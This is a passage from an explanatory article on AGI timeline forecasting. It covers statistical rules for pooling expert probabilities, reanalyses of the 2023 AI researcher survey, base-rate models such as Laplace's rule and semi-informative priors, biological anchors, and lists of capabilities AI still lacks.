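log loss = −Σ [pᵢ ln qᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) ln(1 − qᵢ)].

The published analyses used squared error, which penalises a miss of ten percentage points equally anywhere on the scale. In an example from AI Impacts, one respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Squared error penalises this about as much as a miss from 50% to 60%, even though the curve cuts the chance of a wait longer than 150 years from one in ten to one in 5,000. Log loss penalises it about 26 times as much as the miss from 50% to 60%, after subtracting the loss that even a perfect fit would incur.

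Adamczewski found that the worst squared-error fits matched two points closely but missed the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point. He refitted the data with log loss, with other standard distributions, and with "flexible" curves that pass through all three points exactly. The pooled curve hardly changed each time. This may be because most of the original fits were acceptable, though Adamczewski says he doesn't fully understand why such visible errors had so little effect on the total.

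### The pooling rules

*Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) classifies the many pooling rules statisticians had proposed by then and includes an annotated bibliography. AGI forecasters mostly choose among a handful of these rules.

Suppose three people give a 50%, a 20% and a 5% chance of AGI by 2035. The linear pool averages the probabilities, which gives 25%, and the median takes the middle one, 20%. To find the geometric mean of odds, the analyst converts each probability p to odds, o = p/(1 − p), which gives 1, 0.25 and 0.053. The cube root of their product, 0.0132, is 0.236, which converts back to a probability of 0.236/1.236 = 19%. Extremising then raises the pooled odds to a power above one. With an exponent of 1.5, the odds fall from 0.236 to 0.115, and the probability falls to 10%.

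In the last column of the table, the third answer is 0.1% instead of 5%. The weights wᵢ add up to 1, and here each is one third.

| Rule | Formula | 50%, 20%, 5% | 50%, 20%, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | P = Σ wᵢpᵢ | 25% | 23% |
| Median | P = middle value of the pᵢ | 20% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | O = Π oᵢ^wᵢ, P = O/(1 + O) | 19% | 6% |
| The same, extremised | P = O^a/(1 + O^a), a = 1.5 | 10% | 2% |

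When the third person becomes fifty times more sceptical, the linear pool drops by less than two percentage points and the median doesn't change, but the geometric mean of odds falls by two thirds.

Another rule averages years instead of probabilities. For each probability p, the analyst finds the year at which each person's curve reaches p and averages those years:

F⁻¹(p) = Σ wᵢFᵢ⁻¹(p).

On a graph, this method averages the curves horizontally, while the linear pool averages them vertically. Horizontal averaging needs whole curves, so three probabilities for 2035 aren't enough.

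### Averaging probabilities or averaging odds

The main theoretical argument for the linear pool is that, with three or more possible outcomes, only linear pools satisfy two conditions. The pooled probability of an event must depend only on the probabilities people gave for that event, and if everyone gives the same probabilities, the pooled probabilities must match them. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, credit this theorem to Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981). Under the first condition, adding a question about 2040 to the survey can't change the pooled chance of AGI by 2035.

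The geometric mean of odds fails the first condition. An example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a LessWrong essay, can be adapted to arrival dates. An analyst divides the future into three periods: up to 2035, 2036 to 2060, and later or never. Three people each give 50% to a different period and 25% to each of the others. By symmetry, each period should get a third, but pooling the odds gives each 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. If the analyst instead pools the cumulative probabilities, the chance is 32.5% by 2035 and 67.5% by 2060, so the middle period gets 35%. The analyst could rescale the three original figures to add up to 100%, but the answer for 2035 would then depend on how the later years were divided.

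The essay also describes a case where the linear pool is exactly right. One expert has used all the available information well, the others add nothing, and the reader has no idea which expert that is. The reader should then weight the experts' probabilities equally. Someone who knows little about AI and reads one forecast of 2033 and another of 2057 is in a similar position.

The usual objection to averaging is that experts often hold different pieces of evidence, so the average underuses what they collectively know. Suppose AGI by some date starts at even odds, and two experts each find independent evidence pointing 3:1 against it. Each expert says 25%, so the average is also 25%. Someone who had seen both pieces of evidence would multiply the ratios, reach odds of 9:1 against, and say 10%.

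Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that any weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and too cautious. Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, extended the analysis to whole probability curves and found that weighted averaging, also called linear pooling, tends to spread them out.

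The linear pool's extra spread is a useful correction if people's own curves are too narrow, as *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, points out. Otherwise, it counts against the pool. AI researchers' curves may well be too narrow, since in the fixed-years format more than a quarter of respondents gave a 100% chance that machines would be able to do a retail salesperson's job by 2073.

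Statisticians can also correct the pool afterwards. Gneiting and Ranjan's beta-transformed pool passes the linear average through a curve with two extra parameters, and *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) applies it to forecasts of when a weather event will happen. The parameters must be estimated from past forecasts and their outcomes. Weather services have plenty of this data, but AGI has never arrived, so there is none for estimating the parameters of an AGI forecast.

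One argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it is externally Bayesian, which means that if everyone learns the same new fact and agrees on how strongly it points towards AGI, the pooled probability is the same whether they update before pooling or after. Genest (1984) showed in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that, under certain technical conditions, only the logarithmic pool has this property. For a yes-or-no event, the logarithmic pool is the geometric mean of odds.

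In the example of 50%, 20% and 5%, suppose a new result is twice as likely if AGI will arrive by 2035 as if it won't, so that it doubles everyone's odds. The geometric mean of odds goes from 19% to 32% whether we average or update first. The linear pool gives 40% if we average first and then update. If we update each person first, we get 67%, 33% and 10%, which average 37%. This dependence on order is inconvenient because a baseline is meant to be updated, though three points is small compared with the other uncertainties.

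Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling can be justified as a fair representation of a group, but not as the best use of its evidence. They favour geometric pooling when people share the same information but interpret it differently. AGI forecasters come fairly close to this, since most of them read the same papers and benchmark results. Staff at AI companies are an exception because they also see unreleased systems.

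Experience on forecasting sites also favours combining answers as odds. One commenter on the LessWrong essay reports that averaging log odds (the same rule in another notation) and taking the median both far outperform the mean. However, most of the evidence comes from questions that resolved within a few years, where a forecaster who says 0.1% has often looked up relevant information. A researcher who says 0.1% for AGI by 2035 may know something relevant, or may just have meant "no". The essay's author warns that a single unreliable answer can move the result by any amount on the odds scale, while on the probability scale its influence is limited to its share of the weight.

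### Answers of 0% and 100%

If one of the three people answers 0%, that person's odds are zero, so the product and the pooled probability are also zero, whatever the other two say. Similarly, a single answer of 100% makes the odds infinite and the pooled probability 100%. The exception is when one person says 0% and another says 100%, which leaves the formula undefined. Dietrich and List therefore define geometric pooling only for people who give every possible outcome a probability above zero.

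Many survey respondents give a probability of exactly 0%. In the fixed-years format, this was the median answer for FAOL within ten years. Curve fitting adds more zeros and ones, because a fitted curve can come so close to 0 or 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly that value. Adamczewski notes in his analysis for AI Impacts that this happens more readily to probabilities near 1 than to those near 0. Ordinary software can store a billionth of a billionth, but it rounds one minus that amount to exactly 1.

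Capping gets around the problem. The analyst replaces every answer below some floor with the floor, and every answer above the matching ceiling with the ceiling. For answers of 50%, 20% and 0%, the pooled result depends almost entirely on where the floor is:

| Floor | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 23% |
| 1% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 6% |
| 0.01% | 3% |

A floor of 1% assumes that nobody in the survey has good reason to answer below 1%, and a floor of 0.01% assumes that someone might. The survey data don't show which assumption is right, so Adamczewski rejects the method for headline results and uses it only for comparison. On the ESPAI data, the linear pool gives roughly the same curve as the geometric mean of odds with answers below 10% raised to 10% and answers above 90% lowered to 90%. Using the linear pool therefore amounts to distrusting every answer outside that range. He finds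 this excessive, since half the respondents had been asked specifically for the years by which they thought the probability would reach 10% and 90%.

### Averaging years

Averaging years gives a narrower curve than averaging probabilities. Lichtendahl and colleagues (2013) proved in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* that the two curves have the same mean, but that averaging years (or any other quantity) always gives the lower variance. They also found that averaging quantities performed better on economists' forecasts of growth and inflation, both where averaging probabilities was overconfident and where it was underconfident.

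Averaging years works badly when forecasters disagree widely. Suppose one person's forecast is a bell curve centred on 2035 and another's is centred on 2065, each with a standard deviation of 5 years. The linear pool gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2035, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Averaging years gives a bell curve centred on 2050, still with a standard deviation of 5 years, so the chance is 0.1% by 2035 and 99.9% by 2065. Almost all the probability is then near 2050, which the first person thinks is far too late and the second far too early.

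*Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) shows that when forecasters' quantiles are averaged, the width of the resulting curve doesn't depend on how far apart the forecasters are. Cooke tested the method on 49 studies in which 530 experts had estimated quantities whose true values the researchers knew. A statistical test rejected the averaged quantiles as inaccurate in 28 of the studies, against 2 for the equally weighted linear pool. Only 26% of the individual experts passed the same test, which suggests their estimates needed the extra spread that the linear pool adds.

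These results conflict with those of Lichtendahl and colleagues. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) treats the choice as case by case and proposes a compromise that averages at an angle between the vertical and the horizontal. Cooke's studies look like the closer match for AGI, because AGI forecasts differ by decades, while professional forecasts of next year's inflation probably differ by a point or two.

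A more basic problem with averaging years is that they have no upper limit, whereas probabilities stop at 100%. When ESPAI respondents were asked how many years it would take for FAOL to have a 50% chance, the median answer was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 because a few people gave enormous numbers. Someone who thinks AGI has only a 60% chance of ever arriving also cannot give a year by which it is 80% likely, so they have no number to include in that average.

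The median avoids this. It also gives the same curve whether you take the median probability for each year or the median year for each probability. For example, half the people put at least 20% on arrival by 2048 exactly when half of them reach 20% no later than 2048. Adamczewski gives this convenience as the reason for choosing the median.

The median's weakness is that it can jump when opinion splits into two camps. If 51 of 100 people give a 5% chance of AGI by some year and 49 give 95%, the median is 5%. If two people then switch from 5% to 95%, the median becomes 95%, while the mean moves only from 49% to 51%. The ESPAI answers on FAOL are split this way for 2080 and 2100, with one large group's curves close to zero and another's close to one.

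### Extremising

Extremising means moving an average forecast closer to 0 or 1 to correct for excessive caution. In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that this makes averages more accurate. One of their reasons is that probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. Someone whose considered view is 2% can err upwards by a long way but downwards by only two points, so random errors pull the average towards 50%. Baron and colleagues note that this doesn't affect the median, and it arguably doesn't affect the mean of the log odds either. The other common justification, as in the example of the two experts, is that people with different evidence know more together than any of them does alone.

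Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, derived a rule of this kind with a single adjustable parameter and applied it to geopolitical forecasts from more than 1,300 experts. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a forum post broadly in favour of the practice, raises the concern that researchers who pick the best exponent after seeing the outcomes may be fitting noise. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) offers some theoretical support for extremizing. In its model, a small push towards the extremes helps more often than it hurts whenever forecasters have different information, but it isn't guaranteed to help in any particular case.

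For AGI the direction of the push is itself in doubt. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) uses the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days. If forecasters give an average of 30% for tomorrow, they have seen signs of rain, and the analyst should raise the figure, even though 30% is below one half. The push should be away from the base rate, not away from 50%. Applied to odds, with B for the odds that the base rate implies, the rule becomes

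O′ = B × (O/B)^a.

If B is 1, meaning a base rate of 50%, this is the ordinary formula, and an exponent of 1.5 lowers the pooled 19% for AGI by 2035 to 10%. With a base rate of 10%, the same exponent raises the 19% to 26%. An analyst who is unsure of the base rate therefore doesn't know whether extremising should lower or raise the estimate.

The case for pushing the pooled probability strongly toward 0% or 100% is weak if most forecasters rely on the same public evidence. Three people who all read the same papers and all say 20% should presumably pool to 20%, but the ordinary formula, which raises the odds to a power, gives 11% with an exponent of 1.5.

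### What other choices do to the 2023 survey

Adamczewski's reanalysis shows how much these decisions matter on real data. Grace and colleagues fitted gamma curves and took the linear pool, separately for HLMI and FAOL. Adamczewski fitted flexible curves, put the answers to both questions into one set, and took the median. AI Impacts gives the years at which each curve reaches 20%, 50% and 80%:

| Analysis | 20% | 50% | 80% |
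|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, published method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, published method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged, medians | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The FAOL median in this table comes from rerunning the published method, and differs a little from the 2116 in the survey paper.

Although no respondent changed an answer, the merged curve reaches 20% seventeen years later than the published HLMI curve and 50% twenty-six years later, but reaches 80% seven years earlier. For 2048, the HLMI curve gives slightly more than 50% and the merged curve gives 20%.

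Merging and taking medians have different effects. Merging brings in the FAOL answers, which are much later. The median makes the curve steeper. In every case that Adamczewski plotted, it starts below the mean and later overtakes it, because a minority with high probabilities props up the mean in the early years and a minority with low ones holds it down in the late years. The raw answers in the fixed-years format show the early part of this pattern before any curve fitting:

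| Question | Mean answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI within 10 years | 18% | 10% |
| HLMI within 20 years | 35% | 30% |
| FAOL within 10 years | 6% | 0% |
| FAOL within 20 years | 12% | 2% |

For full automation of labor (FAOL) within 20 years, the mean probability is six times the median. The choice between mean and median therefore makes a large proportional difference to a baseline for the 2030s or 2040s.

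Adamczewski has high confidence that the flexible curves are an improvement, but their effect is minimal. Merging the questions has a large effect, and he has moderate confidence in that choice. Switching from the mean to the median also has a large effect, but his confidence in it is "very low", and he calls the linear pool, which takes the mean, a reasonable option. So 2073 is more useful for showing how far these choices can move the date than as a correction of 2047.

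He argues for merging partly because of how people use the survey. Of the first 20 articles that cited the 2023 results on Google Scholar, seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Although the two results were published side by side, six of those articles gave only HLMI, the earlier date, and one gave both. He adds that the published curves already merge the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, so anyone who objects to combining different wordings should object to those curves too.

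That point about consistency is fair, but it doesn't settle how much weight each wording should get. More people answered the HLMI question, so Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers until the two counted equally. Equal weights make sense if the two questions are equally flawed measures of the same event. An analyst who thinks the run of questions about particular jobs pushed the FAOL dates later would give FAOL less weight. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, so the merged curve is only partly conditional on that assumption.

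### Disagreement and sampling error

Each pooled curve in the survey paper's charts has a narrow band around it, labelled as a 95% confidence interval. The band shows how far the average might have moved if a different sample of researchers had replied, not how much the researchers' answers differ.

The spread of individual answers can be much larger than the uncertainty in their average. For HLMI within 20 years, the mean answer was 35%, and the middle 70% of answers ran from 4% to 75%, which implies a standard deviation, s, of roughly 30 percentage points. The standard error of the mean is s/√n, and about 860 people answered in this format, so it is about one point. The average is therefore 35%, give or take two points. Ten thousand more replies would make that average more precise but would not reduce the disagreement among researchers.

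Adamczewski replaced the confidence band with one covering the middle half of individual curves. For 2048 it runs from 1% to 60%, so a quarter of respondents gave less than 1% and another quarter more than 60%. For 2103 it runs from 25% to 100%. He considered showing the middle 95% of curves, but that band would have filled almost the whole chart.

A linear pool hides disagreement between people by adding it to the width of the combined curve. Cooke gives the variance of an equally weighted pool as the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means. For the two people centred on 2035 and 2065, that is 25 + 225 = 250, a standard deviation of about 16 years. The gap between them accounts for 90% of that variance. Two people who agreed on 2050 and each had a standard deviation of 16 years would produce a pool just as wide, but new evidence would probably move them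 together. When two confident people are centred 30 years apart, at least one is badly wrong, and finding out why they disagree could be more useful than surveying a third person.

Part of the 1% to 60% range comes from how the questions were worded rather than from disagreement about AI. Two researchers with the same beliefs could fall at opposite ends of the range because they received different versions of the questionnaire. Adamczewski accepts that a purist might call expert opinion unstable instead of divided.

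## Base rates and formal models of arrival

Pooling can't remove an error that most respondents share, so a baseline also needs estimates that don't rest on anyone's opinion of AI. A forecaster can make one by treating AGI as one of many ambitious technologies that scientists have tried to build, and asking how often and how quickly they succeeded. This is called an outside view, whereas an inside view works from the particulars of the case, such as what current systems can do, what they lack and how a developer might close the gap.

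### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident an observer should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising each day, and that before the first day every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

The same reasoning works for a run of failures. Let q be the unknown chance that AGI arrives in any one year. The probability of n failed years in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. After n failures, the chance that the next m years fail too is

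∫₀¹ (1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ dq / ∫₀¹ (1 − q)ⁿ dq = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1),

so the chance of success within those m years is m/(n + m + 1). AI research usually dates its beginning to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. By the end of 2020 it had gone 64 years without producing AGI, and the rule gives 16/81, or 20%, for 2021–2036.

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson works through this calculation and rejects the answer. AGI here means one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. With n = 0, the rule gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Merely counting in months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99%. A forecaster who starts out that optimistic will still be too optimistic after 64 failures.

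### Semi-informative priors

Davidson keeps Laplace's way of learning from failure but replaces the flat starting distribution with one that favours small values of q. In the simplest version its density is β(1 − q)^(β−1), which has a mean of 1/(β + 1). This mean is the first-trial probability, p: the chance of success in the first year, as judged before anyone has tried. Setting β = 1/p − 1 and repeating the integrals gives

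P(AGI within m years, after n failed years) = m / (1/p − 1 + n + m).

Laplace's rule is the special case p = 1/2. A forecaster who uses the formula behaves like someone who had already seen one success and 1/p − 1 failures before 1956, which Davidson calls virtual observations. Using half a virtual success instead of a whole one makes the estimated probability fall faster as failures accumulate, but with p = 1/300 it only lowers the chance of AGI in 2021–2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%.

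That 4.2% is 16/(299 + 64 + 16). At the end of 2026 there are 70 failed years, so for 2027–2040 the formula gives 14/(299 + 70 + 14) = 3.7%, which again rounds to 4%. The six extra failures change the result little because the formula already includes 299 virtual failures and 64 real ones. The probability of arrival rises so slowly that it doesn't reach 50% until m equals 369 years, around 2395.

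Davidson bases his choice of 1/300 on several groups of comparable cases. He considers the most relevant group to be ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and he lists 11 successes with a median completion time of 75 years. Because this list leaves out failures, he settles on a 25% chance of success within 100 years, which corresponds to p = 1/300. Technologies that transformed work and society are much rarer, and if there have been two, p should be below 1/130. The best data concern famous mathematical conjectures, which had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year, but Davidson doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. He calls all these arguments fairly weak and accepts any value of p from 1/1000 to 1/100.

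For 2027–2040, the formula gives these results for different first-trial probabilities and start dates:

| First-trial probability | Start in 1650 | Start in 1956 | Start in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 3% | 11% | 16% |
| 1/100 | 3% | 8% | 10% |
| 1/300 | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| 1/1000 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Possible start dates include about 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought with symbols, and about 2000, when a billion dollars could buy roughly the computing power of a human brain. The choice matters a good deal if p is high, because a forecaster who expected quick success learns a lot from each failure, but it hardly matters if p is 1/1000.

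Moving the start back to 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always wanted to automate their work, cuts the chance for 2021–2036 to 0.2% with p = 1/300 if every year counts equally. That gives a year in the Bronze Age the same weight as a year of modern research. When Davidson instead weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 count as between 139 and 220 trials, and the chance rises to about 3%.

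### Counting researchers or computing power

Because calendar years are a crude measure of effort, Davidson also tries counting each 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI as one trial. He sets the first-trial probability so that the result would match the calendar-year result if AI research had grown by 4.3% a year, like American research as a whole. The number of AI papers grew by about 11% a year, so each year contains roughly 2.5 times as many trials as it would at 4.3% growth. The 64 failed years then count as 159 years of 4.3% growth and the next 16 as 40, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/(299 + 159 + 40) = 8%.

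The third version counts each 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run as a trial. It gives higher results because computing power was getting cheaper while developers were spending more on it, so many trials would occur in the years to 2036. Half of the weight also goes to models that start counting only when a training run first used as much computation as a human brain does in two weeks, which excludes almost all the failed trials.

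| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

These are Davidson's estimates for AGI by 2036, given none by the end of 2020. The low column combines p = 1/1000 with cautious forecasts of future inputs, and the high columns combine p = 1/100 with aggressive ones.

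To reach a final figure, he gives each of the three kinds of trial an initial weight of 30% and leaves 10% for the possibility that AGI can never be built. He then shifts weight away from the versions in which AGI was most likely by 2020. The resulting probability of AGI is 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

### The case for ignoring current systems, and against it

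The formula uses no information about any AI system. Davidson compares the forecaster to someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned only what resources went into AI each year and that AGI still doesn't exist.

Neither an impressive demonstration nor a bad year for the industry changes the base rate. It also determines how strong other evidence must be to justify a higher probability. To get from 8% to 50%, a forecaster needs evidence about current systems that is 11.5 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it isn't. If the base rate is 4%, the evidence must be 24 times as likely.

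The method also limits how much sceptics can infer from researchers' long failure to build AGI. If the chance in 1956 was 1/300 a year, 64 years of failure lower it only to 1/364. Anyone who puts AGI by 2036 at 1% must already have thought, before the field began, that AGI would probably take many centuries.

An obvious objection is that the method ignores the best evidence about AGI, which is what current AI systems can do. The formula gives 4% for 2027–2040 whether the best program of 2026 can only play chess or can do most of a software engineer's job. In 2021 this omission made near-term estimates too high, as Davidson acknowledges, because AI systems were plainly years away from AGI. He calculated that ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 would cut his central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. No system had met his test by the end of 2025. Today the omission probably makes the estimate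 too low, because AI can do far more than it could in 2021, but the formula counts the years since then only as a few more failures to reach AGI.

Davidson replies that his number is a starting point, to which people should add the evidence he excluded, and that those who trust that evidence more should rely on his number less. He also left out judgements such as "we are 40% of the way to AGI" because it is unclear whether anyone can make them reliably. This is a good reply as long as people use the number as he describes. Averaging it with expert surveys, however, would treat a prior as a competing forecast and dilute evidence that should be used to update it.

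A second objection is to the assumption that the chance of success is the same every year, since nobody could have built AGI in 1957. Davidson tested models in which several independent parts must all be finished before AGI arrives. With the chance of success in the first century held fixed, the 4.2% estimate rises to 5.4% for two parts and 6.9% for a hundred, because these models shift probability from early years to later ones.

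### Growth phases and research insights

The economist Robin Hanson describes history as a series of growth modes, each with its own typical time for the economy to double. The critical essay *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him putting the current doubling time at fifteen years and naming AI as the most likely cause of the next transition to faster growth.

Epoch AI reviews a forecast built on this idea. The forecast fits a distribution to the number of times the economy doubled between past transitions, then uses it to estimate how many doublings will pass before the next one. At the current rate, the economy will double about five times between now and 2100. Combined with a judgement about how likely AI is to cause the transition or follow soon after it, this gives an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and 21% by 2100. The result depends heavily on the choice of distribution, because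 a long-tailed Pareto distribution implies far longer waits than an exponential one. There have been too few transitions to show with much confidence which is right.

Another model is based on a count of research insights. Discoveries at least as important as the LSTM, a neural-network design from the 1990s for processing sequences, were found to have accumulated at a roughly steady rate since 1945. The unknown is the fraction of the insights needed for AGI that researchers already have. Suppose the count began at zero in 1945 and the steady rate continues. Because 81 of the 105 years from 1945 to 2050 have passed, AGI can arrive by 2050 only if researchers already have at least 81/105, or 77%, of the necessary insights. The chance of AGI by 2050 is then the probability that the fraction is at least that high.

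In Epoch AI's summary, the insight model gives an 8% probability of arrival by 2050 and a median arrival date after the year 3000. Its weakest assumption is that insights come at a steady rate. They may come more slowly once researchers have made the easy discoveries, or faster as more people and money enter the field. Counting insights also leaves out progress from building larger systems with known methods.

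### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra drafted *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, the most influential inside-view model of its time. It compares the computation needed to train transformative AI with the amount developers will be able to afford.

Cotra estimated the requirement from several biological quantities, called anchors. One is the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ operations a second for thirty years, or about 10⁹ seconds, that comes to 10²⁴ operations. Another is all the computation in animals' nervous systems over evolution, which Cotra put at about 10⁴¹ operations. Others start from the number of parameters in the brain or the genome and add an assumption about how much thinking a model has to do at each training step. Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them into one very broad distribution.

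The affordable amount depends on how fast computing gets cheaper, how much developers will spend and how quickly better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result. The arrival curve follows directly:

F(y) = P(computation required ≤ computation affordable in year y).

In Epoch AI's summary, this curve reaches 50% in 2052, far earlier than any of the outside-view models:

| Model | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
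|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
| Semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | 20% | After 2100 |
| Growth phases | 3% | 8% | 21% | After 2100 |
| Research insights | 4% | 8% | 15% | After 3000 |

The four models give roughly the same probability of AGI by 2030, but their probabilities for 2050 differ by a factor of six. The outside-view models assign a large probability to AGI arriving centuries from now, perhaps after several breakthroughs that nobody has imagined. Cotra's model assumes that known methods, given enough computation, will probably be enough to produce AGI.

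In 2022 Cotra moved her own median twelve years earlier, to 2040, with a 15% probability by 2030 and 60% by 2050. According to Epoch AI, this was partly because she now thought a less capable system would be enough to count as transformative, and partly because she had become more confident that scaling up deep learning would produce one. Neither reason involves the biology. Her median moved this far in two years while the framework stayed the same, so the anchors evidently left a great deal to judgement.

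### What faster algorithmic progress implies

Measurements of algorithmic progress have changed even more. Davidson relied on an OpenAI analysis which found that better algorithms had cut the computation needed to reach a fixed score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate the gain at about sixfold a year.

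A simple version of the anchors, which Davidson also considered, shows how much the rate matters. It spreads 80% of the probability evenly over the twenty powers of ten between 10²¹ operations (a brain running for two weeks) and 10⁴¹ (evolution), or 4% each, and leaves 20% for higher requirements. For illustration, we assume that a frontier training run at the end of 2026 uses 10²⁶ operations and that this amount never grows. Better algorithms still make each run equivalent to a larger one using 2020 methods.

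| Algorithmic gain per year | Worth of a run in 2026, in 2020 operations | Powers of ten gained in the next ten years | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 10^27.4 | 2.35 | 13% |
| 6-fold | 10^30.7 | 7.8 | 51% |

In the second row, AI has already passed 9.7 powers of ten without reaching AGI, which rules out 39% of the original probability. The next 7.8 powers hold 31% of the original probability, which is 51% of the 61% that remains. Fast progress lowers the probability of AGI by ruling out more of the low estimates, but also raises it by bringing the remaining estimates closer. Here the second effect is much larger.

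The 51% figure is not reliable enough to use as a forecast, because changing one poorly measured input can move the model's answer from 13% to 51%. The sixfold figure measures how efficiently developers can match results that AI has already achieved. It may not apply to abilities that no system has yet, and it may not hold for another decade.

Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts from models based on computation now centre on the 2030s, and they want independent researchers to test such models as rigorously as climate models, by comparing predictions with outcomes as evidence comes in. One prediction that can already be tested comes from the lifetime version that Davidson tried, which gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the time a training run reached 10²⁴ operations. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3 in 2020, and developers have since gone well past 10²⁴ without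 producing AGI. This counts against the lowest anchor but is little evidence about the higher ones.

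## Lists of missing capabilities

Models based on computation assume that a large enough training run will supply whatever abilities AI still lacks. Forecasters who doubt this can instead list the missing abilities, or capability gaps, and estimate when developers will close each one. Unlike a survey median or a base rate, a list shows which new results should change the forecast. But turning the list into a probability takes further assumptions, and forecasters who make different ones can get very different answers from the same list.

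### Where the lists come from

The most direct way to list missing capabilities is to ask experts. In 2019 and early 2020, an interviewer asked 25 researchers in machine learning, neuroscience, cognitive science, mathematics and philosophy what deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) could not do that HLMI would need. HLMI here meant AI that matches average adults on tests of the abilities needed for economic tasks, whatever it costs to run. The interviews, published in 2021, produced a list of 40 limitations, from networks' weakness against deliberately altered inputs to their lack of conscious perception.

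The number 40 means little, because some items overlap and the interviewer chose people for the variety of their views, not to measure how common each view was. The experts also disagreed about which items mattered. Optimists expected more data and computing power to provide many of the missing capabilities, or thought that intelligence didn't need them, while pessimists thought that essential ideas were missing.

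Parts of the list soon became outdated. Pessimists counted language and reasoning among the missing skills, and one interview question was why nobody could yet automate writing the discussion section of a scientific paper. Language models now write such sections routinely.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, start from psychology instead. They define AGI as AI that matches a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of cognitive ability. Their list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of statistical work on test scores. As *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains, they leave out six physical or sensory abilities, such as smell and touch. Ten abilities remain, each worth 10 points:

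| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film after watching it | 2 | 4 |
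| Long-term memory storage | Recall yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React quickly to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage because it could not carry what it learned from one session to the next. In retrieval, both models scored zero out of four points for avoiding hallucinations (confident falsehoods).

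*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* gives a third, much shorter list of six problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. It agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues about continual learning, but not about planning. GPT-5 got full marks for planning on their list by solving puzzles such as fitting three cities into a 14-day trip, while *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* says language models have made no progress on planning. Both could be right about their own tests, since arranging flights is far easier than breaking a year-long project into parts.

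The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists in LEAP's eighth wave which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. Its post on the wave gives the panelists' AGI dates but not their answers to this question. The question is broader than missing capabilities, since regulation or a chip shortage could also block AGI.

### Gaps that have narrowed since GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues' project page lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still relies on the group's 2025 scores. Evidence about newer systems therefore has to come from other tests.

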